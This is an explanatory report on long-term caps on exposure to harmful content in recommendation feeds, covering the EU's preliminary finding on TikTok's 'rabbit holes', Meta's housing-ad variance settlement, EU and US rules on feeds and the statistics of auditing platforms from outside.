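In September 2026 TikTok settled a similar lawsuit by Alabama, the first of the state cases with a trial date. It agreed to pay up to $300 million and to change how the app works for teenagers there. The settlement does not resolve New York's allegations.

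### The European Commission's preliminary finding

On November 6, 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* that TikTok's main feed appeared to violate the Digital Services Act. The Commission objected to the "rabbit hole effect", in which the more a user interacts with one type of video, such as videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of it the feed recommends. It provisionally concluded that TikTok had neither properly assessed this risk nor taken effective measures against it.

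Unusually, investigators deliberately excluded videos that were illegal or against TikTok's rules. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials cited trends such as "what I eat in a day", which can look harmless in isolation. The finding is directly relevant to long-term constraints because a rule that judges each video separately would not restrict these videos. Officials described the case as the first time that EU regulators had directly challenged the engagement-based ranking of a major social media platform.

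The Commission obtained internal documents and data from TikTok and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. It did not have access to the exact algorithm and used investigative tools that officials said had taken two and a half years to develop. The officials told journalists that TikTok's existing safeguards work poorly. They said that dispersion is ineffective, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while.

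The Commission's more measured press release states that TikTok's measures to diversify the feed "do not sufficiently reduce how often similar content is recommended", according to Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026). This wording allows that dispersion reduces repetition somewhat. The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms cannot game them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking how large any reduction was. The strength of the evidence depends on how the investigators chose the 20,000 videos and whose feeds they came from. The number alone is weak evidence, since it is less than three times what one teenager watched in two weeks.

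Isola identifies a similar gap in TikTok's own evidence. The company rated the risks from users' engagement as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. It based the lower rating partly on how many videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion applies to videos that TikTok leaves up, so the removal figures do not measure whether someone still gets a fifth video in a row on the same theme. A useful measure would be how often, and for how long, users receive such sequences with dispersion switched on and off.

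The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly ask for, stop using viewing time to choose recommendations, make its controls easier to use and test the algorithm regularly. The Commission believes the ranking currently gives viewing time priority over a user's request to see less of something, which would explain why the effect of "not interested" fades.

None of these proposals sets a numerical cap. Few people use feed controls, and some of those at risk may explicitly ask for the content that harms them. Removing viewing time could slow the feedback that narrows a feed, but only a limit on the total would guarantee an upper bound. Regular tests would also need care after the dispute over the holdout. TikTok could run many of them on automated accounts, which would show what the feed recommends without exposing anyone to it.

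TikTok rejected the Commission's statements as "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they distort its platform's architecture and its commitment to safety. It added that it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. The finding is preliminary. TikTok can examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult the European Board for Digital Services. If the Commission confirms the breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

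The same proceedings include two other preliminary findings from 2026. One concerns features such as infinite scroll and autoplay (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026), and the other concerns the protection of minors. The feed case has also influenced the Commission's proposed KIDS Act.

### How a limit on repetition can fail

The clearest documented failure is that the limit did not cover everyone. A company can truthfully announce a safeguard that millions of its users don't have, and an average over all users would barely show the gap. If dispersion had halved the number of sad videos for 90% of users, the overall average would have fallen by 45%, which would have looked like a success even though the other 15 million users saw no change. Checking a limit therefore requires separate figures for different groups of users, including those in experiments.

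The internal review also shows that TikTok's labels missed many violations. Almost a tenth of the videos the teenager watched broke the rules. A classifier for sadness probably misses more, because sadness is more ambiguous than the promotion of self-harm.

When a platform limits labelled videos, the ones its classifier missed can take up more of the feed, because they fill some of the freed places. Suppose that 73% of the videos a ranking would choose for someone are sad, and the classifier recognises 80% of those. The platform then limits labelled sad videos to 10% of the feed. If the other candidates fill the remaining places in their usual proportions, the sad videos that the classifier missed grow from about 15% of the feed to 32%. In total, about 42% of the feed is sad, even though the labelled videos stay within the 10% limit.

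Narrow categories could have a similar effect. The teenager's feed mixed videos about sadness, hopelessness, loneliness and suicide. If each theme had its own limit of one video in ten, the four together could fill 40% of a feed. TikTok has not disclosed whether it groups related themes, so this weakness is possible but undocumented. Categories may also miss new trends. One defined around "extreme dieting", for example, may not include a popular series about what people eat in a day.

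It is also unclear over what period a limit should count videos. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) summarises Amnesty International research in which a few sad videos led a child's account to a stream of depressive ones, some about suicidal thoughts, in less than an hour. A weekly cap of 50 such videos could allow all 50 within that hour. A rule that compares each video only with the previous ten would break up the stream, but it would allow the same density every day for months. Refreshing the feed would also give users a new allowance if it erased the record of what they had already seen. A platform can avoid this by clearing the user's inferred interests but keeping the exposure count.

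Finally, the penalty may be too weak. As in the earlier example, a soft limit has no effect on a video whose lead in predicted engagement exceeds the penalty. The Commission's claim that viewing time outweighs "not interested" is consistent with a weak penalty, but a classifier that fails to recognise similar videos would produce the same result. Someone with access to TikTok's logs could distinguish the two by checking whether the videos that kept appearing carried the relevant label. Labelled videos would have appeared despite the penalty, so TikTok would need to raise it. Raising it would not affect unlabelled videos until the labelling improved.

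## Setting and checking the limits: surveys, law and audits

Outsiders cannot check whether TikTok keeps to its limit on repeated videos, because the company has not published the terms. To make a limit checkable, someone has to specify what the platform counts, whose exposure it adds up, over what period, how much it allows and the penalty for a breach. A careless or self-interested choice on any of these points can let the platform meet the limit without protecting anyone.

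### What goes into a cap

Suppose a user scrolls past 40 sad videos after one second each and watches ten others for a minute each. A cap on the number of videos would count all 50, while a cap on viewing time would count less than 11 minutes, nearly all of it from the ten. Viewing time is probably closer to what affects the person, but a platform could comply with a cap on it by showing more sad videos and making them shorter.

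Counting by account is easiest for platforms, but one person may have several accounts, and one company may own several apps. A limit can also apply to every user, to the average user or to a given share of users. Only a limit that applies to every user protects the person with the heaviest exposure.

A rolling window applies the limit to any seven days in a row. This prevents a platform from using one week's full allowance on Sunday and the next week's on Monday, which a calendar-week limit would permit. The platform needs to store only seven daily counts per user and category.

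The size of the limit has the least scientific support. No experiment has compared several levels of a weekly cap, so any number chosen today is partly a guess and should be easy to revise.

How high a company sets the controller's penalty for breaking a cap depends partly on the legal or commercial penalty the company itself would face. Suppose breaking a cap earned a platform 2% of its turnover and the chance of a fine were one in five. Even with the Digital Services Act's maximum fine of 6% of turnover, the expected fine would be only 1.2% of turnover, so the platform could still expect to profit from breaking the cap.

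### Users, platforms and regulators

Users know best what they want to see less of, and limits they set for their own feeds raise few objections about paternalism. But few users use ranking controls, so a system that depends on personal limits would miss nearly everyone unless it had sensible defaults. People also relax their own rules at weak moments, so a platform could let users tighten a limit immediately but make them wait a day to loosen it.

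Platforms have the data to set a good limit but a financial reason to set a loose one. Regulators have less of a conflict of interest, but they work slowly and get most of their information from the platforms. Regulators could reasonably set the counting method and a minimum level of protection, while users could choose stricter limits. There are four main tools for measuring whether a limit works, and each can give misleading results.

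Content labels are the most direct measure, because a platform can apply them to every video. But the platform can also easily manipulate them without changing the feed. If it counts the videos that a classifier rates as more than 50% likely to be sad, raising the threshold to 80% immediately lowers the total. Creators can also make the total wrong by disguising what they post.

Surveys measure something closer to the user's own judgment, but the results depend on who answers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users regret their last session. If 5% of the satisfied users and only 1% of the regretful ones answer a survey, the platform receives about 45 satisfied answers and one regretful one, so it records a regret rate of about 2% instead of 10%. A platform can deliberately produce a similar error by asking when users are likely to answer favorably, or by asking about single videos when the problem is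 the length of the session.

Stated goals, such as "no more than half an hour of news a day", avoid some of this because the user sets them in advance. The wording and the default still influence which goals users set, and users can want things that harm others. For example, Milli and colleagues built a feed from the posts people most wanted, and it kept nearly all the attacks on the opposing party.

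Outcome measures such as sleep, mood or well-being are more useful for choosing a cap than for enforcing one. They are the hardest measures for a platform to fake, but also the hardest to use, because ranking changes have little measurable effect on well-being and a user's mood has many other causes. A regulator would struggle to justify fining a company because its users slept badly.

### A legal target for housing advertisements

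The most fully documented case of a regulator turning a social goal into numerical targets for a ranking system concerns advertising. The Justice Department's summary of *United States v. Meta Platforms* describes a June 2022 lawsuit that followed an investigation by the US housing department. The government alleged that Meta's software decided who saw housing advertisements partly on the basis of characteristics such as race and sex, so that even if an advertiser targeted everyone in a city, the software would show the advertisement mostly to one group. Meta denied wrongdoing and settled. The civil penalty was $115,054, the legal maximum but a trivial sum for a company of Meta's size. More importantly, the settlement required Meta to build a new delivery system and meet numerical targets under court supervision.

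The targets compare two audiences. The eligible audience contains everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has recently seen any advertisement on Meta's platforms, and heavy users count for more because the calculation weights people by how many advertisements they saw in the past 30 days. The actual audience contains the people who were shown this one. The gap between them, which the settlement calls variance (it is unrelated to the statistical term), is

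variance = ½ × Σ|eligible share − delivered share|,

with the sum taken over the groups. If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience but men get 40% of the impressions, the variance is ½ × (10% + 10%) = 10%. It is roughly the share of impressions that would have to move to another group to close the gap.

Since the calculation uses an advertisement's total impressions, this is a long-term constraint over the advertisement's whole run. The settlement also adds a second measure, coverage, which is the percentage of advertisements whose variance stays within 5% or 10%. *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), by Guidehouse, the consulting firm that served as outside reviewer, gives the targets and the results for May to August 2024.

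| Variance limit | Required, at least 300 impressions | Achieved | Required, more than 1,000 impressions | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

The requirements rose in three steps during 2023. At first, 72.2% of larger advertisements had to meet the 10% limit for race. By the end of the year, the required share was 81.0%, the figure the Justice Department had announced in January.

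Advertisements with fewer impressions have looser targets, which makes sense because their audience mix varies more by chance. If the eligible audience is half male and each impression goes to a man or a woman at random, an advertisement with 300 impressions will miss an even split by more than five percentage points about 8% of the time. With 1,000 impressions, that falls to about once in 600 cases. A cap on one user's exposure to a kind of video over a few days would be subject to the same noise.

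### From target to controller

Meta calls its solution the Variance Reduction System. Each time a user could see an advertisement, Meta's software holds an auction in which every candidate gets a score:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that Meta's system periodically measures the variance of each housing advertisement, then multiplies the bid by a factor that raises or lowers its chance of winning. An advertisement's total is its bid times its action rate, plus a quality score. The action rate is the predicted probability that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. In an invented example, a bid of 2, an action rate of 0.05 and a quality score of 0.02 give a total of 0.12, which loses to a rival at 0.13. Multiplying the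 bid by 1.2 raises the total to 0.14, and the advertisement wins.

This resembles the boost in Morik and colleagues' controller, but Meta's system uses a trained model instead of a fixed formula. The model receives the latest variance and a numerical summary of the viewer, but not the viewer's race or sex, and predicts whether raising or lowering the bid will reduce the gap.

Imana and colleagues tested the result from outside by buying pairs of identical advertisements. They declared one advertisement in each pair as housing, which switches the system on, and left the other undeclared. To stay within Meta's rules, they advertised things other than housing, such as golf and a hair product. They ran 36 pairs, each advertisement for 24 hours on a budget of $20.

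Half of the pairs measured race. In all 18, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. In 15, it was below 5% with the system. The researchers had no access to the eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average results of the advertisements that used the system. This is a weakness, because those advertisements were bound to look close to their own average. The raw figures are more convincing. The audience for the hair product was 60–65% Black without the system and 43–44% Black with it.

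### How a platform can meet the target and miss the goal

Imana and colleagues found several ways Meta could comply with the settlement without giving more people access to housing. The settlement counts impressions, so showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to a single woman would count as perfectly balanced. Counting the people reached would fix this. A cap on harmful videos, by contrast, should count repeated showings to the same person.

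Coverage creates a larger loophole because it gives every advertisement above the minimum size the same weight. The researchers estimated the effect using about 33,000 political advertisements with 1.3 billion impressions in total. The race target allows 19% of advertisements to exceed the 10% limit. Those advertisements would account for 19% of impressions if they were chosen at random, but 78.9% if they were the largest. There is no evidence that Meta exempted the largest advertisements, but the rule permits it. A content cap written as "95% of users must stay below 30 sad videos a week" would have a worse version of the same defect, because the platform would lose least by obeying it for light users and exempting the 5% with the heaviest exposure.

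In 2023 the figures included only advertisements that began and ended within the same four-month reporting period, so one that ran for five months was never counted. From 2024 they included every advertisement that ended in the period.

A system can also equalize reach by reducing it for every group. In the paired tests, the system reduced the number of people reached by an average of 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12%. In four of the six comparisons that used the hair product, both groups saw the advertisement less. Meta's design is the cause, since an alternative that splits the advertiser's budget reached more people in every group at a lower cost. A target could prevent this by also setting a minimum total reach.

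Meta voluntarily extended the system to advertisements for jobs and credit, where no legal target applies, but it had less effect there. When Imana and colleagues declared the hair product advertisement to be a job or credit advertisement, its audience was 55–60% Black, much closer to the result without the system.

### What the outside reviewer could see

Guidehouse recalculated the coverage from Meta's data and got the same figures to a tenth of a percentage point. It also built an artificial data set of ten million users and 10,000 advertisements to check the sampling and the estimates of race. These are useful checks on the arithmetic, but Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer, paid it, supplied the totals for each advertisement and did not release data on individual users. As Imana and colleagues point out, a reviewer that runs no test advertisements has little way to find out whether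 the totals are true.

Meta estimates a user's race from their surname and postal area. In the artificial data, both variance and coverage changed with the probability required to count a user as a member of a group. Guidehouse accepted Meta's threshold of 50% as standard practice. The equivalent for a content cap would be a reviewer who checks the weekly count of sad videos but accepts the company's own decision about which videos are sad.

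The Justice Department's case summary, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports by Guidehouse, the latest from October 2024 with a correction that December. The settlement's term was to end on June 27, 2026, so the thresholds bound Meta for two and a half years after they took full effect. Once they expire, Meta can keep, weaken or drop the system unless other law prevents it.

### European duties on ranking

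EU law sets no comparable number for feeds. The Digital Services Act relies mainly on general duties, above all to assess and reduce risks. The largest platforms must also explain the main criteria of their recommenders and offer at least one version of each that does not use profiling (the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests).

The non-profiling option limits which signals a feed can use, and only for people who choose it. It doesn't limit totals, and a feed without profiling may still rank posts by their overall popularity. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to make the option easier to find and to stop switching users back to the profiled feed. The order made users' choice persist across visits, which matters more for habitual use than for a single visit.

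For minors, the Act requires a high level of privacy, safety and security. Guidelines from July 2025, more than 60 pages long, set out what this could involve (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). The European Commission specified in them that a platform cannot escape the duty merely by banning children in its terms and conditions. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, the guidelines were the first regulatory framework to distinguish implicit engagement signals from explicit user input, and they recommend that a user's feedback have a "lasting impact" on the feed. They also call for platforms to protect minors from content, such as videos about dieting, that is risky particularly when seen repeatedly. This provision is closer to a long-term constraint than anything else in EU rules on feeds, but it doesn't specify a number of exposures or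 a period of time, and the guidelines are not binding.

The Commission has started to enforce the general duties. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and recommender together made the app addictive, nine months before its separate finding on "rabbit holes". The February case is mostly about features, and a platform could add a pause to the scroll and switch off autoplay while still showing a user just as many sad videos per minute.

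The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, published on September 17, 2026, would turn some of the guidelines into binding rules. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it. Children under 13 generally could not open their own accounts, 13- and 14-year-olds could have only a parent-supervised "mini account", and teenagers could open ordinary accounts from 15. Platforms would have to apply protections covering recommenders and addictive design unless they had established that a user was an adult.

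Article 9 of the proposal would ban designs that are intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors. Galissaire lists its examples, including autoplay, endless feeds "without meaningful breaks", notifications that pull minors back and rewards that expire if the user stays away. Banning most of these would only limit features. The requirement for breaks could become a constraint on sessions if the law set how many items or minutes may pass between them. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, frequent breaks helped users of a very moreish feed, but a single break after an hour would presumably help much less. The screen time restrictions in mini accounts are a clearer case of a long-term constraint, and they apply regardless of what the child watches.

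Some members of the European Parliament want to go further and ban engagement-based recommenders for minors, as SCL's *European Parliament committee calls for new EU measures* reports. Such a ban would remove the incentive that drives much of the problem, but it would not guarantee low total exposure to any one kind of content. A child who followed twenty accounts about dieting would still get a feed full of diet videos.

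The Digital Fairness Act, a consumer-protection law that the Commission also proposed in autumn 2026, is expected to cover many of the same design practices. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that these two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The term's legal meaning will determine how much a platform can test. Words such as "likely" and "excessive" cover tricks that no legislator has thought of. If the law sets a numerical limit instead, a company's engineers know exactly what to build, but its lawyers also know exactly what the company can get away with.

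### American limits on time and signals

U.S. states have acted before Congress. California passed a law in 2024 that restricts "addictive feeds" for minors, defined as feeds that select content using information about the user or the user's device. Feeds of accounts the user has chosen to follow are largely exempt. Parents can permit an addictive feed, but platforms must set a default limit of one hour a day for children. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, also from 2024, requires parental consent for such feeds and for notifications at night. Virginia followed in 2025 with a default limit of one hour a day per app for users under 16.

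A larger change came from a lawsuit. In August 2026, the California Attorney General announced that 51 attorneys general had settled with Meta over features that they said drive compulsive use by children. A trial had begun on August 18, and the parties filed the agreement on August 26, according to *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026). *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (Rijo, 2026) reports that payments could reach $17.1 billion and that Meta would have six months to comply.

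Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day, which they can turn off only with a parent's permission. Meta says the limit applies to combined time on Facebook and Instagram, including time on several accounts if the company detects that they belong to one person. Separate limits for each app would allow four hours a day. The apps are also blocked by default from midnight to 6 a.m. Most of the terms last ten years. The advocacy group EPIC adds that teenagers can choose a chronological feed without personalisation, that parents can make it the default, and that independent auditors will check compliance for five years.

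The two-hour limit is a long-term constraint that applies over a day and uses a hard stop instead of a gradual penalty. It is much simpler to verify than a content cap because nobody has to classify videos. But it doesn't restrict what users watch during those two hours. If videos last 30 seconds on average, a teenager can watch 240 a day, and with the mix that TikTok's reviewers found in one teenager's history, 175 of them would be about sadness or personal struggles. The limit could also make the ranking more aggressive, since a platform with only two hours of a user's day has more reason to keep the user watching for all of them.

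Users may also move to another app, which the settlement takes into account. According to EPIC, about 30% of the money depends on TikTok and YouTube adopting matching restrictions and making their own payments, and Meta's limits become tighter if they do.

| Rule | What it limits | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Housing-ads settlement | Difference between eligible and actual audience over an advertisement's run | Long-term constraint on exposure |
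| Meta's settlement with the states | Two hours a day by default for minors | Long-term constraint on time |
| California law | One hour a day of addictive feeds by default for minors | Long-term constraint on time, plus limits on signals |
| Digital Services Act, non-profiling option | Use of personal data, if the user opts out | Limit on signals |
| KIDS Act proposal, Article 9 | Autoplay, endless feeds, certain notifications and rewards | Limit on features |
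| KIDS Act proposal, mini accounts | Screen time at ages 13 and 14 | Long-term constraint on time |

None of them caps how much of one kind of content a person sees. Legislators seem to prefer limits on time and features, which are easier to define and, in the United States, easier to defend in court.

### The free-speech objection

Technology companies argue that the First Amendment protects choosing and ordering posts because it is a form of expression, like a newspaper's choice of articles. The Supreme Court partly agreed in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Texas and Florida laws that restricted content moderation. The majority wrote that a platform engages in expression when it compiles a feed using its own standards for acceptable posts.

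The same opinion did not address feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how users behave, without regard to independent content standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately that an algorithm which just shows people what it predicts they will like might deserve different treatment. Defenders of the new laws rely mainly on this distinction, arguing that a newspaper editor's choices express a view, whereas a ranking that maximises predicted watch time may not. The weakness of this argument is that real feeds, such as X's and Facebook's, combine engagement predictions with deliberate penalties for spam, violence or low quality, so a court would have to separate the two.

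In September 2025, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the restrictions on addictive feeds in California's law stand for the time being. NetChoice, a trade association that includes Meta and Google, had asked the courts to block the law, but the judges found that it had not shown the law to be unconstitutional in most of its applications. Whether a feed is expressive depends on how it works, and the court had little information about that. The judges blocked a separate rule that hid like counts from minors by default. They did not decide that engagement ranking lacks constitutional protection, and a single company could still challenge the law based on its own algorithm.

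The expression argument could also expose platforms to liability. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another appeals court reasoned that if recommendations are the platform's own speech, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for other people's posts does not cover those recommendations. The case concerned a ten-year-old who died after attempting a "blackout challenge" that TikTok had recommended.

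The legal risk of a cap depends largely on how it defines its target. American courts apply their most demanding test to laws that single out speech by its subject, and few laws survive it. A statute that limited weight-loss or sad videos would single out a subject, but a limit on total time would not, nor would a weekly limit on the number of videos about any one topic. The per-topic limit has a better legal chance than a limit on named subjects, but it would also restrict someone who happily watches only chess videos. Letting users choose which subjects to limit would avoid most of the difficulty, because the government would only require a working control.

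Meta accepted the two-hour limit in a settlement during a trial, so no court had to rule on whether a state could have imposed it. The housing case had a firmer legal basis because it enforced a long-standing ban on discrimination in commercial advertising. It is therefore a weak precedent for content caps, though it is useful as an engineering example.

### Testing compliance without the source code

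Sarah Cen and Devavrat Shah developed a statistical procedure for auditing a platform's feeds without reading its code in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (2021). The auditor only needs to supply inputs and observe the resulting feeds. The procedure tests rules of the form "the feed should be similar for these two inputs", for example for users who differ only in a characteristic that the platform is not supposed to exploit.

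The auditor first chooses a statistical model of feeds with some unknown parameters, such as the share of posts on each topic. The auditor then makes the most precise unbiased estimate of those parameters from each of the two feeds. These estimates represent the conclusions of a very impressionable user, who learns as much as possible from the feed. The platform fails if the estimates differ by more than chance would explain. Otherwise it passes, because even this user would reach much the same conclusions from either feed.

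With a single parameter, the share of sad videos, the platform fails if

(m/2) × (a − b)² ÷ (p(1 − p)) > 3.84,

where m is the number of videos in each feed, a and b are the two observed shares, and p is their average. The value 3.84 sets the rate of false alarms at about 5%. If about 10% of videos are sad and each feed contains 500, the test detects a difference in the observed shares of more than 3.7 percentage points. With 50 videos per feed, the difference has to exceed about 12 points. A short audit could therefore miss a feed that is twice as sad as the one beside it.

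Cen and Shah also found conditions under which a platform can pass the audit with little loss, and a diverse supply of content helps. When both feeds are varied, it is harder to draw firm conclusions from either, so the platform has more freedom in what it shows. This gives platforms a reason to diversify, but it might also let a platform hide a difference between the feeds by mixing in enough unrelated posts.

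The procedure makes the strong assumption that the posts in a feed are independent draws from a fixed distribution. It also needs large samples and works only as well as the auditor's model. If the model records only topics and the two feeds differ in tone, the platform will pass. The auditor must also choose inputs that differ only in the relevant respect, which is hard when a platform uses thousands of facts about each user.

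A long-term cap breaks the independence assumption because a controller that has just shown three sad videos is less likely to show another. 500 videos from one account are therefore not 500 independent observations. The similarity test also can't show whether a feed is within the cap, since two feeds can be identical and both far above it. To test a cap, an auditor could run many accounts for the whole window, have each linger on sad videos, and record each account's total as one observation. If none of 300 independent accounts exceeds the cap, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such accounts would.

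A small number of test accounts can reveal that a platform protects some users less than others. TikTok did not apply its limit on repetition to a tenth of users. If it had assigned new accounts to that group at random, 30 test accounts would have had a 96% chance of including at least one without the limit. Detecting a holdout of 1% with similar confidence would take about 300 accounts.

The auditor also needs a separate set of labels. If the platform's classifier misses many sad videos, an auditor who relies on its labels could certify a feed that human reviewers would fail. The rule should therefore specify whose labels count and how much error it allows, including the video or two by which even a controller that works properly exceeds the limit.

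Platforms may recognise test accounts and treat them better, much as Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. Automated accounts also behave more simply than people. Records of what real users saw avoid both problems, and the Digital Services Act allows approved researchers to request such data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks. Those records would include heavy users and people in experiments, but they come from the company under investigation. An auditor could check them against feeds that volunteers record, since the platform cannot easily distinguish volunteers' accounts from anyone else's.
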